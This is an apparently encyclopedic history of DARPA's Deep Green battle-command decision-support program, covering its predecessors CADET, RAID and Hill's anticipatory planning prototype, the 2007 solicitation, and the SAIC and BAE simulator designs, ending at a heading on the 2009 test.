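# Deep Green: DARPA's battle-command decision-support program

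## Before 2007: how a brigade plans, and earlier attempts to automate it

In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Deep Green, a program under the Army officer John Surdu. DARPA wanted software that would simulate many ways a battle could unfold and warn a brigade commander when to prepare new options. According to the solicitation, quoted in Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007), the result would be a commander who "rarely reaches a point on the operation at which he has no options."

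### How a brigade staff plans

A brigade is a formation of a few thousand soldiers, and usually the smallest one whose headquarters has a planning cell. Its staff follows a fixed sequence of steps called the Army's military decision-making process. *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation* (Hill, 2001), a doctoral dissertation by an Army officer, describes the process as it stood in the 1997 field manual. The staff starts with the order from the next higher headquarters, lists the tasks it states or implies, and restates the mission as a task with a purpose, a time and a place. The commander adds guidance and an intent, a short statement of what the operation must achieve. The intelligence officer works out what the enemy might do and identifies the most likely and most dangerous possibilities.

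The staff develops courses of action (COAs) against these. Each COA is a candidate plan that specifies which units do what, where, when and why. A valid COA must accomplish the mission, fit the available time, space and resources, and have an expected gain that justifies its casualties. The staff records it as a sketch (a map with symbols for units, objectives and axes of attack) and a written statement of a few high-level tasks. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes the next step, in which a handful of officers spend two to eight hours "wargaming" the COAs. They talk through each one against an enemy COA, action by action, and estimate routes, timings, losses and supplies. They record the result in a synchronization matrix, a chart with time periods as columns and functions such as maneuver, intelligence and logistics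 as rows. The commander compares the wargames and picks one COA, which the staff turns into an order.

When the enemy does something the wargame did not cover, hours of staff work lose their value, and the staff has to improvise a new plan in whatever minutes the fighting leaves. The Strategy Bridge's *Penetrate Uncertainty* traces this observation to the Prussian general Moltke, who held that no plan reaches with certainty past first contact with the enemy's main force. It also criticizes the Army's process for still giving too little direction on how to adapt. In *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an interview for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, Surdu recalled that in his infantry brigade headquarters, events often overturned a plan before the brigade could even begin to carry it out. Other officers had told him much the same. These accounts are anecdotal,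 but they describe the problem he set out to solve.

Surdu argued that staffs cannot simply prepare more plans because there are too many possible outcomes for people to keep in mind. If each of two sides has three options, there are nine pairings, and if each pairing can turn out two ways at three later points, the staff has 72 futures to follow. A future is one way the operation could unfold given the options that all sides take. Surdu said staffs therefore traditionally prepare one or two COAs, perhaps with a few branches, which are contingency plans for a change during the operation. Kott and colleagues put the usual starting number at three or more, which is still small compared with the number of possible futures.

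Officers often describe the contest of speed between two commands with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. A commander observes events, orients by fitting the reports into a picture of the situation, decides, and acts. The action changes the situation and the loop starts again. The side that gets round faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* uses the loop as a generic model of how militaries decide, and it makes the weakness of the staff process easy to see: a deliberate decision takes hours, and the enemy does not wait for it. (Surdu would later present Deep Green as a replacement for the loop.)

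### CADET: expanding a sketch into a schedule

The wargame was the natural candidate for automation because it was the slowest step. From the mid-1990s the Army funded the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which automated the wargame and left the choice of COA to people. An officer entered the sketch and statement on a map interface. These typically included 5 to 50 units, 2 to 20 high-level tasks for both sides, and a network of passable terrain. CADET expanded this into a plan of up to 500 detailed actions.

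CADET plans in small increments because the parts of a battle plan depend on each other too closely for a program to plan first and schedule afterwards. Whether a unit arrives minutes before or after the enemy changes its job, and a detour to avoid detection changes the timing and fuel use, and hence the tasks. In each increment, CADET takes the most significant and most constrained tasks and uses expert rules to break them down into 10 to 20 activities, about 5 percent of the finished plan. It then assigns units and times, finds routes with a standard shortest-path algorithm, and estimates losses and supplies before starting the next increment. Kott and colleagues found that both much larger and much smaller increments gave worse plans.

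CADET models enemy responses with a rule taken from the staff's own wargame, action-reaction-counteraction. For example, when one friendly unit has to pass through another's lines, both are exposed to artillery, so CADET looks for enemy guns within range and, if it finds any, adds an enemy artillery strike to the plan. It then searches for friendly units that could locate the guns and fire back. CADET stops there because further moves were too uncertain for the added detail to help the planner.

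CADET follows a single line of moves without exploring alternatives at each point, and it rarely goes back on an earlier choice. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program finishes it anyway and highlights the conflict, which the officer can then fix or accept as a risk. The method takes about 20 seconds on a laptop, and users could follow it. But Kott and colleagues acknowledge that one badly guessed enemy reaction can make a large part of the plan wrong.

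The experimenters took five brigade-sized offensive scenarios from Army exercises, along with the synchronization matrices that human staffs had made for them by hand. CADET produced matrices for the same courses of action, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2 to 3 percent of its entries. The experimenters then prepared every matrix in two styles, one uniform and machine-like, the other with human-looking misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations, which made 20 packages. Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages from different scenarios without knowing how the plans had been made. They judged correctness, completeness and consistency with current practice on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant typical quality.

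CADET's plans received an average grade of 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours and a human plan about 16, or 40 times as long. However, the 16 hours are an estimate from people who knew similar exercises, and the 0.4 leaves out the time to enter the sketch. The grades call for more caution than the times, because nine judges with four packages each gave only 36 gradings, and the scores varied so widely that a real difference of a full point could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment does show that experienced officers who didn't know which plans were CADET's did not find them plainly worse.

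A second trial, at Fort Leavenworth, compared a team of eight officers using CADET and other aids with a team of eight working by hand. The aided team finished much faster, with products of comparable quality. Observers saw no sign that the tools pushed it towards textbook plans, which had been the main worry. In the experiments, users had difficulty reading CADET's synchronization matrices, although they used that format every day. Kott and colleagues suspected that such a matrix works as shorthand for one's own reasoning but explains someone else's poorly.

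DARPA later used CADET in its program for the Command Post of the Future, the shared map and planning software that Deep Green would have to fit into. But CADET supported planning only before an operation began, and its developers listed continuous replanning during execution among the gaps still to fill.

### RAID: predicting the enemy during the fight

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making program (RAID) did cover the fighting itself, but on a much smaller scale, with infantry below battalion level against insurgents in a city. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes software with two modules. The first predicted enemy actions. A Bayesian belief network, a graph of linked probabilities, inferred the mood and probable goals of each enemy team from its behavior. Linguistic Geometry, a game-solving method, predicted movement. The scenarios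 were far too complex for exhaustive search (Ownby and Kott give a figure of 10 to the power of 10,700), so the method used a few general heuristics to limit the number of moves it examined. Since the enemy's best move depends on what the friendly side does, the module also recommended friendly moves with each prediction. The second module looked for feints, decoys and concealed forces.

Two experiments in 2005 compared RAID with a human staff. A commander of the friendly force fought each scenario twice in an Army combat simulation, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts, two in operations and two in intelligence. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. The commander had 18 four-man teams and five Stryker armored vehicles. Five experienced wargamers ran 20 three-man insurgent teams and did not know whether the commander was using RAID or the staff. Each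 game covered a square kilometer of city and lasted about two hours. Play stopped every 15 minutes so the commander could receive a new forecast for the next half hour. The score combined mission progress, enemy killed, and friendly and civilian losses.

The games with RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the human staff were equally good, a result at least that favorable to RAID would still occur about one time in four. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the averages were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott report this difference at 81 percent significance, well short of the customary 95 percent. RAID did about as well as four experts, which was the goal for this phase, but there are too few scores to show that it was better. The evidence on prediction alone is stronger. The staff's average error in forecasting enemy positions was twice RAID's, and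 RAID identified demoralized enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes earlier. Of nine attempted feints, RAID caught four and the staff three.

Two conditions of the games limit how far their results apply to a real command post. Both sides had complete and accurate information about all forces, as in chess, though DARPA planned to remove this artificial condition in the next phase. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores measure the quality of its advice but not whether commanders would have chosen to follow it.

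Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, including Kott, looked back on these projects in a 2021 Army Research Laboratory paper, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*. They judged game-solving the most successful of the techniques that RAID tried. They also found that RAID, CADET and similar systems each needed a rigid, precise description of the problem, and that every new weapon or tactic meant a long and expensive manual revision. A tool for a whole brigade would need even more revision, because it would have to cover far more kinds of units and tasks than a street fight involves.

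### Anticipatory planning

CADET made planning faster and RAID helped with reactions, but a staff using either one could still plan first and react later. Huba Wass de Czege, a retired Army general, proposed merging the two activities, according to Hill, who cites a personal communication from October 1999. Under "anticipatory planning", the staff maintains as many friendly actions against as many enemy actions as it can, rather than committing to one COA and following it to the end. It drops those that events rule out and keeps planning ahead on those that become more likely.

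Surdu, a fellow doctoral student of Hill's at Texas A&M University, was working on a closely related problem. In 1999 he and two colleagues presented OpSim, which ran simulations alongside an operation. OpSim compared the current situation with the plan, used simulation to judge whether a difference mattered, and alerted the decision maker when the plan was at risk, but it could not repair the plan. *Anticipatory planning support system* (Surdu, Hill and Pooch, 2000) proposed a design that would, and Hill built the prototype.

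The prototype stored the plan as a tree. Each node held a possible state of the battle, with the position and strength of every unit, and each link between nodes held the actions of both sides that led from one state to the next. As reports came in, monitoring routines simulated forward from the actual situation to the time of a given node and measured how far the result differed from the state stored there. A controlling routine then ranked the nodes by their likelihood, their closeness in time and the number of continuations they already had, and sent planning routines to the most pressing ones. The planning routines generated new continuations with a genetic algorithm, a search method that builds better candidates from the best of the previous round. In Hill's tests they added three continuations at a time: one that favored the friendly side, one that favored the enemy, and one in which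 both sides did as well as possible.

The most demanding test had two battalions on each side and an operation that departed entirely from the prepared plan. Hill let the system run five planning routines at once. After the first report, at about five minutes, four of them were still extending the old plan. At nine minutes, four had moved to the new situation, and at fourteen minutes, all five had. In another test, the operation left the plan and later returned to it. The system followed it away and back but wasted effort planning the same stretch twice, because a tree cannot join two paths that reach the same state.

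Hill's prototype is the nearest ancestor of Deep Green for which there is evidence. Hill's full name for the approach was "Anticipatory Planning and Adaptive Execution", and DARPA's call for Deep Green, as quoted in Really Rocket Science's *Darpa Goes “Deep Green”*, asked for a system that "interleaves anticipatory planning with adaptive execution". Given this shared wording and the fact that Surdu ran the program, it is safe to infer that Deep Green descended from Hill's work.

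The prototype was still far from ready for use in a brigade headquarters. A second simulation supplied the "actual" battle, so the reports were always correct. Hill left out the component that would turn late, partial and contradictory reports into a reliable picture, and called that an open research problem. No commander used the system in the tests, and no live opponent tried to defeat it. Hill knew of no existing military planning system that worked like the prototype, and neither CADET nor RAID did. In 2007, a brigade commander still had no tool that tracked many possible futures during a real operation.

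## 2007: what DARPA asked for

DARPA published its call for such a tool on July 16, 2007, according to Washington Technology. The solicitation, BAA07-56, divided the work into six tasks. Three covered the main components: the Commander's Associate, which is the user interface; Blitzkrieg, which simulates the battle; and Crystal Ball, which steers the simulation and follows the real operation. The other three were automatic generation of courses of action, integration, and testing. DARPA at first planned to choose the best bidder for each task separately and bar the tester from the other tasks, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*. A revised solicitation, BAA08-09, kept the tester independent but let a single team build the whole system.

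DARPA also paid for a preliminary study of the language the components would use to exchange plans and predictions. *Deep Green Seedling Language for Investigating Myriad Eventualities (LIME)* (Goldman, Nelson and colleagues, 2007) draws its requirements from the solicitation, experts and worked scenarios. One scenario follows the intended system through a full cycle in a fictional river battle adapted from a tactics workbook.

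### One cycle of the system

A Marine battalion holds the east bank of a river that vehicles can cross only at three bridges, from north to south: Cujo, Tragedia and Garagiola. An enemy mechanized regiment will arrive in about 30 minutes, and the battalion must defeat or at least delay it. The commander's cautious option is to defend the bridges and keep the tanks in reserve. The bold option is to have two companies draw the enemy towards the southern bridges while the tanks and two more companies cross at Cujo and strike its flank. If the bold option fails, the enemy will face a much smaller force when it crosses the river than it would under the cautious option.

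The commander draws each option on a digital map and explains it aloud. Sketch to Plan, one half of the Commander's Associate, converts the drawing and speech into a structured plan and fills in missing details. When it can't fill in a detail, it has to ask the commander. For example, it might ask when the reconnaissance company should fall back, what will stop another company from firing on it by mistake, or how many aircraft "as much air support as possible" means. In his interview with AFCEA, Surdu called this step a major hurdle. A pilot project had shown that software could recognize the symbols in a sketch, but nobody had tried to make it understand the plan the symbols represent.

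The staff also enters options for the enemy. Its first guess is an attack on Cujo and Tragedia, but the enemy could attack any one bridge, any two or all three, which makes seven possibilities. The enemy could rush or carefully prepare each of these, which makes 14. Combined with two friendly options, that gives 28 pairings, not counting differences in weather.

Crystal Ball adds what the headquarters knows about each unit's fuel and weapons, including the uncertainties, and gives Blitzkrieg a starting situation and a time limit. It also directs Blitzkrieg to particular contingencies, such as whether the fog clears or the requested aircraft arrive. Blitzkrieg simulates how the options could unfold and returns pieces of a futures graph, which Crystal Ball joins into one. Like Hill's tree, the graph links possible states of the battle by the actions that lead from one to the next, but paths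 in the graph can merge when they reach similar states.

Crystal Ball scores each future on its estimated likelihood, its value (how far it advances the commander's intent) and its flexibility (how many of the branches leading out of it lead to better futures). Before the fighting starts, the commander can use the graph to find, for example, the smallest number of air sorties that gives the bold option an acceptable chance, or to pick a future and trace back the decisions that lead to it.

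Then the battle begins, and reports come in through the Army's command systems. The main enemy force rushes the Tragedia bridge, where the defending company is struggling, and nobody attacks Garagiola. Crystal Ball raises its estimate of the likelihood of futures in which the enemy breaks through at Tragedia, prunes futures that are now very unlikely, and prompts the commander for new options. The commander sketches four: send the company at Garagiola north as reinforcement, send it over its own bridge to attack the enemy's flank, commit the tanks, or destroy the Tragedia bridge from the air. Blitzkrieg simulates these too.

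When the commander has a choice to make, Crystal Ball opens Sketch to Decide, the other half of the Commander's Associate. Really Rocket Science reports that DARPA described it as a "comic strip" of possible futures, similar to the game books in which a reader's choice determines the next page. Surdu wanted it to show indirect effects. For example, any commander knows that nobody can cross a destroyed bridge, but may not have thought about the supplies that can no longer cross either. Once the commander chooses, the orders go out through the Command Post of the Future (CPOF), where Surdu guessed that Deep Green would be one icon on the display.

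Goldman and colleagues also sketched how headquarters at two levels could link their systems. A regiment's Deep Green would send candidate plans to its battalions. Each battalion's system would simulate those plans with its own commander's additions and send the resulting futures back to the regiment. The regimental commander could then see, for instance, that two battalions were counting on the same reserve.

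The design assumed that the shared picture of the battlefield was correct. Goldman and colleagues state that Deep Green would not try to make it more accurate or more timely. RAID's 2005 games and Hill's tests had made much the same assumption. It matters in the river battle, where the commander of the reconnaissance company wrongly believes that the enemy has not seen the company. Blitzkrieg can simulate both possibilities, and the design allows Crystal Ball to keep several candidates for the current state, but Crystal Ball cannot determine which is true until a report reveals what the enemy knows.

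### How Blitzkrieg was to differ from other combat models

An ordinary combat model produces one result per run. To see a range of results, analysts run it hundreds or thousands of times and group the outputs. This is slow, and Surdu added that most models favor the middle of the statistical curve, so unusual results rarely turn up. DARPA wanted "a new kind of combat model" (solicitation passage in Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield*, 2007) that would produce many qualitatively different futures directly.

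Surdu's example was a meeting of two forces. An ordinary model runs a series of attrition calculations and reports a statistical distribution of casualties and outcomes. Blitzkrieg would instead split the encounter into distinct outcomes. One side might collapse quickly. One side might break off as it starts to lose, leaving the other to decide whether to pursue. Both might suffer heavy losses, withdraw and regroup. Blitzkrieg would estimate the relative likelihood of each outcome with a mixture of rules of thumb and calculation, then keep simulating from each until it met a stopping condition. Averaging these three outcomes would give two moderately damaged forces still in contact, which none of them leads to.

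The method requires deciding which differences between futures matter. Goldman and colleagues define "qualitatively different" informally as different in an interesting way. A full fuel tank and a mostly full one normally belong to the same future, while a mostly empty one belongs to another. But if the mission requires a completely full tank, full and mostly full belong to different futures. The right grouping therefore depends on the plan, and they expected the software would sometimes have to fall back on a generic rule.

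They also concluded that conventional game-solving would not be enough. The minimax method assumes the opponent will always find the strongest reply, and chooses the move whose worst result is least bad. Deep Green had to allow for an enemy who does something nobody foresaw, and for neutral groups and aid agencies whose aims are not simply the opposite of the commander's. DARPA was still interested in technology from RAID, which had used game-solving, as a possible source for brigade-level combat modeling and automatic option generation.

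### Why the graph needs pruning

To illustrate how fast the graph grows, suppose each of the nine pairings of three options a side leads to four events in succession, such as a river crossing or an air strike, and each event can turn out in three ways. Every pairing then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 futures, and the whole graph has 9 × 81 = 729. A fifth event would bring the total to 2,187. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) mentions that the system might recruit extra computers when a problem proved too difficult, but in this example tripling the computing power would allow only one more event. Goldman and colleagues warned that the graph could grow without bound, and gave Crystal Ball two ways to control it: pruning unlikely branches, and adding a future only if it differs qualitatively from those already there.

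It is easy to underestimate how often pruning will discard the future that actually occurs. Suppose that the three outcomes of every event have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and that Crystal Ball discards any future with less than a 1 percent chance within its pairing. It keeps 31 of the 81 futures in each pairing, or 279 of the 729 in total. The 50 futures discarded from each pairing have a combined probability of 13.6 percent, so the battle would end in a discarded future about one time in seven.

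The commander then loses the options prepared for that future and has to start a new cycle from the actual situation, under fire, which is the surprise Deep Green was supposed to prevent. Merging similar futures before pruning greatly reduces this danger. If only the number of good, middling and bad results matters, and not their order, the 81 paths lead to 15 distinct situations. The same 1 percent rule discards five of these, with a combined probability of 1.7 percent. Futures in a real battle are harder to merge because timing matters, as when a bridge is lost in the first hour rather than the fourth.

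The exact percentages in this example are also an assumption. Goldman and colleagues acknowledged that Deep Green could not calculate real likelihoods, because the graph would never contain every option open to every side. Its figures would depend on the number and quality of the options that people entered, on Blitzkrieg's accuracy and on the incoming reports. Deep Green would assign no likelihood to an enemy move that nobody had entered. DARPA asked for software that would drop improbable futures and also cover outliers, but gave no rule for balancing the two.

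### Targets and tests

Surdu expected work to begin in the second quarter of fiscal year 2008 (January to March) and to run for three phases of about 12 months each, ending in early 2011. In the first phase, Deep Green had to analyze three options for each side and present the results in under 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, it had to do so in three minutes. Even the first target was ambitious, since a wargame took hours by hand, but it was still too slow for the river battle, in which the battalion has only 30 minutes.

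The missions in phase one were medium-intensity conventional combat and the fighting in smaller conflicts. Phases two and three would add peacekeeping, humanitarian aid and the "three-block war", the idea that troops may have to fight, keep the peace and deliver aid all within a few city blocks.

DARPA planned two tests in each phase, about six months apart. The first would check progress and the second would determine whether the system had met the phase's goals. Goldman and colleagues understood from the solicitation that OneSAF, an Army combat simulation, would stand in for the outside world.

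Response time is easy to measure, but a system could meet the three-minute target by generating futures that never happen. Surdu's more telling measure was whether the system gives enough warning for a commander and staff to do better with it than without it. He did not yet know how far ahead the warnings would come.

Softpedia's *The Big "Deep Green" Machine comes out to play* (2007), which relied on a report in The Register, described wargames between a normal headquarters staff and one a quarter the size using Deep Green. Neutral observers would judge the two without knowing which was which. Blind judging guards against prejudice for or against the machine, as it did in the trial of CADET. It would be difficult here because anyone who saw the headquarters could count the staff, so the observers would have to judge from the orders and the results of the battle. An equal score would show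 that the software saves labor, but not whether a full staff makes better decisions with Deep Green than without it, which is closer to what a commander would want to know.

### Objections to the design

Deep Green would have moved part of the OODA loop earlier, although Surdu presented it as a replacement for the loop because planning and execution would run at the same time. In the solicitation, as Defense Industry Daily quotes it, "the OO part of OODA is done many times" before the commander has to decide, which means that observing and orienting are repeated in advance. DARPA also kept Boyd's vocabulary for its goal of holding the enemy "firmly inside our decision cycle". A commander who has already examined a situation can act as soon as it arises, but somebody still has to observe and orient to recognize which situation has arisen. If the graph does not contain that situation, the whole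 loop starts again. The benefit would therefore have depended on how often the real battle stayed within the graph.

A second dispute was over whether people or computers should generate the options. DARPA admitted in the solicitation that "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." Surdu said publicly that many research projects had computers propose options for people to choose from, whereas in Deep Green people would create the options and the software would explore where they led. Yet DARPA also planned a few modest efforts to generate options automatically, for use in later phases, and in its long-term vision both the commander and the computer would produce options. At first, the computer would only make "clever mutations" of human ones.

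The argument for letting the computer contribute is that a staff can overlook the moves that would surprise it. A staff that expects an attack on Cujo and Tragedia will prepare for that attack, and the futures graph will omit the others. An automatic generator can instantly list the other combinations of bridges. However, mutations stay close to the ideas they start from, so they are better at filling in a pattern than at finding a new kind of move. Goldman and colleagues identified a related difficulty with military doctrine. If the software treats doctrinal rules as firmly as physical limits, it rules out unconventional plans, and if it ignores them, it suggests grossly unrealistic ones. They recommended that the language mark the two kinds of constraint separately.

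The system was less purely "commander-driven" than the slogan implied. Sketch to Plan had to supply the details that a commander left out, and a detail such as the time of a withdrawal can decide a battle. Officers using CADET had already accepted a good deal of machine-generated detail when the COA was their own. They may have resisted mainly the idea of a machine choosing the overall approach, though DARPA acknowledged the resistance only briefly and gave no reasons for it.

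Defense Industry Daily worried that commanders would come to rely on Deep Green. Because battles are unpredictable, they would have to use the tool well without depending on it, and the publication judged that almost every earlier system of this type had failed to achieve both. It also gave the best answer to this objection, which is that commanders who have explored many possible outcomes beforehand have thought them through, and they keep that benefit even if the computer stops working. This answer holds for a full staff that uses the software to extend its own thinking, but it is much weaker for the quarter-sized staff in the reported test, which would have too few people to take over by hand.

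Goldman and colleagues considered the opposite failure, in which the commander trusts the software's warnings so much that no option looks safe. Against a stronger enemy, every option has some countermove that ends in disaster, and the program might find them all. They replied that the graph also shows where the disastrous futures branch off from the good ones. If the cause of a bad branch can be detected before that point, the commander can watch for it and change course in time. This works for a shortage of aircraft, which a headquarters knows about in advance, but not for the reconnaissance company that the enemy has secretly spotted, because the commander would learn that it had been spotted only from the consequences.

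## 2008–2009: what the contractors built

An Army contracting office received 11 bids to build the whole system. In June 2008 DARPA hired two companies to each develop a complete version. BAE Systems received $5.2 million and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) $6.6 million, both for about a year's work. Applied Research Associates had won the separate testing contract on May 23, according to Defense Industry Daily.

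The same list dates SAIC's award to June 11, 2009, but the year must be 2008, because the contract number contains "08", the work was due to end on July 30, 2009, and SAIC (2008) announced the award on June 12, 2008. SAIC valued the contract at more than $42 million if DARPA exercised both one-year options, so the first year accounted for less than a sixth of the potential total.

BAE worked with Northwestern University and the Palo Alto Research Center. SAIC's subcontractors included the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and Charles River Analytics. Charles River was to build a graphical interface for exploring large numbers of possible outcomes, for just over $2 million with all options. USC Viterbi reported the institute's share as $5.9 million on April 6, 2008, but the version of its article that appeared on Phys.org five days later gave $7.6 million,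 and neither version explains the figure. The larger sum exceeds SAIC's entire first-year contract, so it must include later years or other work.

Paul Cohen, who led one of the institute's two groups, explained in the Dr. Dobb's article *'Deep Green' Models Rapid, Unexpected Change* that the program's name recalls Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The comparison is loose because, unlike a commander, a chess program sees the whole board and knows every legal move. Cohen's earlier research on how to represent episodes gave SAIC a basic concept for its design, the "fluent", something that holds true over a stretch of time.

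Both teams called their simulator SimPath, so DARPA had probably dropped the name Blitzkrieg by then. The two programs worked very differently.

### SAIC's graph of tasks

Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues describe SAIC's design as of 2008 in *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*. A plan consists of task nodes, each recording one task. Planners fill in the task's name, activity, resources, precondition, expected duration and stopping condition, which can be a time, a place, a meeting with another unit or an event such as coming under fire. The system updates the percentage completed during the operation. The remaining fields list the tasks that could come next and the likelihood of each.

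A new plan is a simple chain of these nodes. The simulation adds alternatives, such as a unit turning left instead of right at a junction, or running into the enemy. The chain then grows into what SAIC called a probabilistic fluent graph, its version of the futures graph, with the current task at the root. If a task contains a choice that leads to different next tasks, the software splits it in two. This produces many nodes, but Pratt and colleagues preferred many simple tasks to a few complicated ones.

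Unlike Hill's tree, the graph can contain loops. A unit may patrol until it meets the enemy, or clear a building and have to clear it again after the enemy returns, which happens often in peacekeeping and counterinsurgency. Loops save space, but a unit clearing the same building for the third time has lost soldiers, and Pratt and colleagues do not explain how the graph would track such losses. The graph also has dead ends, where no remaining task can lead to the goal, and a commander would want to know about these before entering one.

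Whenever a simulated task ends or an event interrupts it, a routine called the branch-chooser does one of three things:

- If the designers have switched off branching for that kind of event, it lets the underlying combat model produce a single result and adds no node.
- It can prune the path, in which case it stops the simulation there and records the state and the reason in the graph.
- It can let the path continue and set how much detail the simulation will use from that point.

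SAIC planned to run each path many times to estimate the likelihood of each next task. This approach was closer to an ordinary combat model than to what DARPA had asked for. SAIC kept the repeated runs and tried to reduce the computation they required.

### Three levels of detail

The main saving in computing time was to come from using three kinds of model. Entity modeling, the most realistic and by far the slowest, represents individual tanks, soldiers and aircraft in the Army's OneSAF simulation. Aggregate modeling treats whole squads, platoons or companies as single objects and calculates their losses with Lanchester equations. Qualitative modeling resembles the board game Risk, comparing the strengths of the two sides on a simplified map and rolling dice.

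The Lanchester equations, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, describe how two forces wear each other down. For aimed fire, they are:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Here B and R are the strengths of the blue and red forces, r is the rate at which one red vehicle destroys blue ones, and b is the rate at which one blue vehicle destroys red ones. Each side loses vehicles in proportion to the number shooting at it, so bB² − rR² stays constant. If 50 blue tanks meet 40 equally good red ones and both sides fight to the end, blue wins with √(2,500 − 1,600) = 30 tanks left. The equations are quick to compute, but they leave out surprise, terrain and morale unless somebody adjusts r and b to reflect them.

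SAIC's choice of model depends on how likely a future is and how far ahead it lies. Two plan horizons mark the distance, and each can be a time, such as the next 72 hours, or a point in the plan, such as reaching a given line on the map. *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Time-Critical Planning/Replanning* (Pratt and Franceschini, 2009) sets out the rule most clearly. The percentages come from the 2008 design, where they are labeled notional.

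| Likelihood of the future | Before horizon 1 | Between the horizons | After horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Entity | Aggregate | Qualitative |
| 25–50% | Aggregate | Qualitative | Qualitative |
| Below 25% | Qualitative | Qualitative | Qualitative |

The system calculates the likelihood of a future by multiplying the likelihoods of the links that lead to it. If the tanks in the river battle have an 80 percent chance of crossing the Cujo bridge and, once across, a 70 percent chance of reaching the enemy's flank, the flank attack has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the attack falls before the first horizon, the system simulates it tank by tank. The failed crossing has a likelihood of only 0.2, so the system uses the Risk-like model for it.

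Then a scout reports anti-tank weapons covering the bridge, and the chance of crossing drops to 40 percent. The flank attack now has a likelihood of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and moves down to the aggregate model. The likelihood of a failed crossing rises to 0.6, and the system simulates it in detail for the first time, possibly after the tanks are already on the bridge.

The system does not account for the severity of a possible future when it chooses how detailed a model to use, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to prevent surprise. Pratt and colleagues acknowledge that some unlikely futures have severe consequences and need attention. Staff can color each task as desirable, borderline or undesirable, but the colors do not affect the choice of model. The system simulates a 10 percent chance of losing the battalion in the same detail as a 10 percent chance of a short delay, and it does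 not simulate futures below some minimum likelihood at all. A simple improvement would have been to multiply each future's likelihood by the loss it would bring and allocate detail by the result.

The rule also limits the better models to very few futures. Of several futures that exclude one another, at most one can have a likelihood above 50 percent, and at most three can be above 25 percent. In the earlier example of a battle where each event has three outcomes, with chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the most likely future has a 36 percent chance after two events and just under 22 percent after three. Even if all these events happen before the first horizon, only the first qualifies for entity modeling, and everything from the third event onwards gets the Risk-like model.

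SAIC planned a module that could have helped, called Motivational and Unconventional Local Effects (MULE) and based on the prediction software from RAID. MULE would use past patterns to fill in local details, such as where the fighters are and which ground matters most. It would then simulate the fighters' behavior, including whether they fight or run and tactics such as hiding among civilians. Pratt and colleagues meant it for states whose likelihoods are "relatively poor", which could mean either that the states are unlikely or that the estimates are unreliable. If they meant unlikely states, MULE would have simulated at least some of the neglected futures in more detail.

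### Simulation cloning

SAIC also wanted to avoid simulating the same events twice. In simulation cloning, the computer runs a battle once up to a branch point, then copies the running simulation and lets each copy follow a different path. If three versions of a 60-minute battle diverge after 40 minutes, running them separately takes 180 minutes of simulated time. Cloning takes 100, because it runs the 40 shared minutes once and then 20 minutes for each copy. The copies can run at the same time on different processors, and the system can delete a copy as soon as its COA looks clearly worse than the others. Cloning saves more simulated time the later the paths diverge.

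Pratt and colleagues describe a design in progress and report no test results. They call the basic approach sound because parts of it had worked in other projects. But OneSAF still needed to be extended to handle branches and probabilities, and the team had not yet chosen software for the qualitative model.

A year later, Pratt and Franceschini also report no tests. They place the same graph in a broader planning system that would also model indirect effects. For example, if an attack disables a dam's generators, factories lose power, but if it destroys the dam, the land downstream floods as well. When a report contradicts the system's information or adds to it, the system reruns only the parts of the graph that depend on the changed information. The reports must be in a standard format, and Pratt and Franceschini admit to a "leap of faith" that other software would reliably convert them.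 Hill had left the same problem open in 2001.

### BAE's qualitative simulator

BAE's team came closer to the new kind of combat model DARPA had wanted. In *Hybrid Qualitative Simulation of Military Operations*, Hinrichs, Forbus and colleagues describe a simulator that mostly ignores exact numbers and tracks only the thresholds that matter. For instance, it records whether an enemy company is within weapon range, rather than that the company is 3,127 meters away.

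For each state, the simulator determines which quantities are rising or falling and which thresholds they could reach next, then creates a new state for every consistent combination. When two companies approach each other, the next threshold is weapon range. Once they are in range, both lose strength, and the fight can end when one side is destroyed or when a commander breaks off because losses are too high. Each ending becomes a separate future, much as in Surdu's example of two forces meeting. The team covered 156 types of military task by reducing them to about 20 basic behaviors, and those to a few processes such as moving and firing.

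The number of states grew quickly, so the simulator limited it, mainly by dividing the battle into separate engagements. It first found where opposing units could come within weapon range of each other, then used their possible speeds to check whether they could be there at the same time. It simulated each such meeting separately. If two independent engagements have ten possible endings each, one combined graph needs 100 end states, while two separate graphs need 20 in total. For a typical course of action, this division cut the number of end states by a factor of 17.

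A second program then estimates how likely each next state is. It simulates each state 1,000 times with a randomized version of the Lanchester equations, stops each run at the next threshold, and counts how often each next state occurs. The simulator drops the very unlikely ones, usually between a third and half of all states. BAE still used repeated runs, but each run covers only one short step.

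Hinrichs and colleagues also had to remove fuel and ammunition from BAE's simulator because, with them included, the simulator generated the possibility at every step that every unit might run out. It therefore could not account for differences in fuel, although Goldman and colleagues had used a fuel tank as their standard example of a difference that can matter.

### The outside test of 2009

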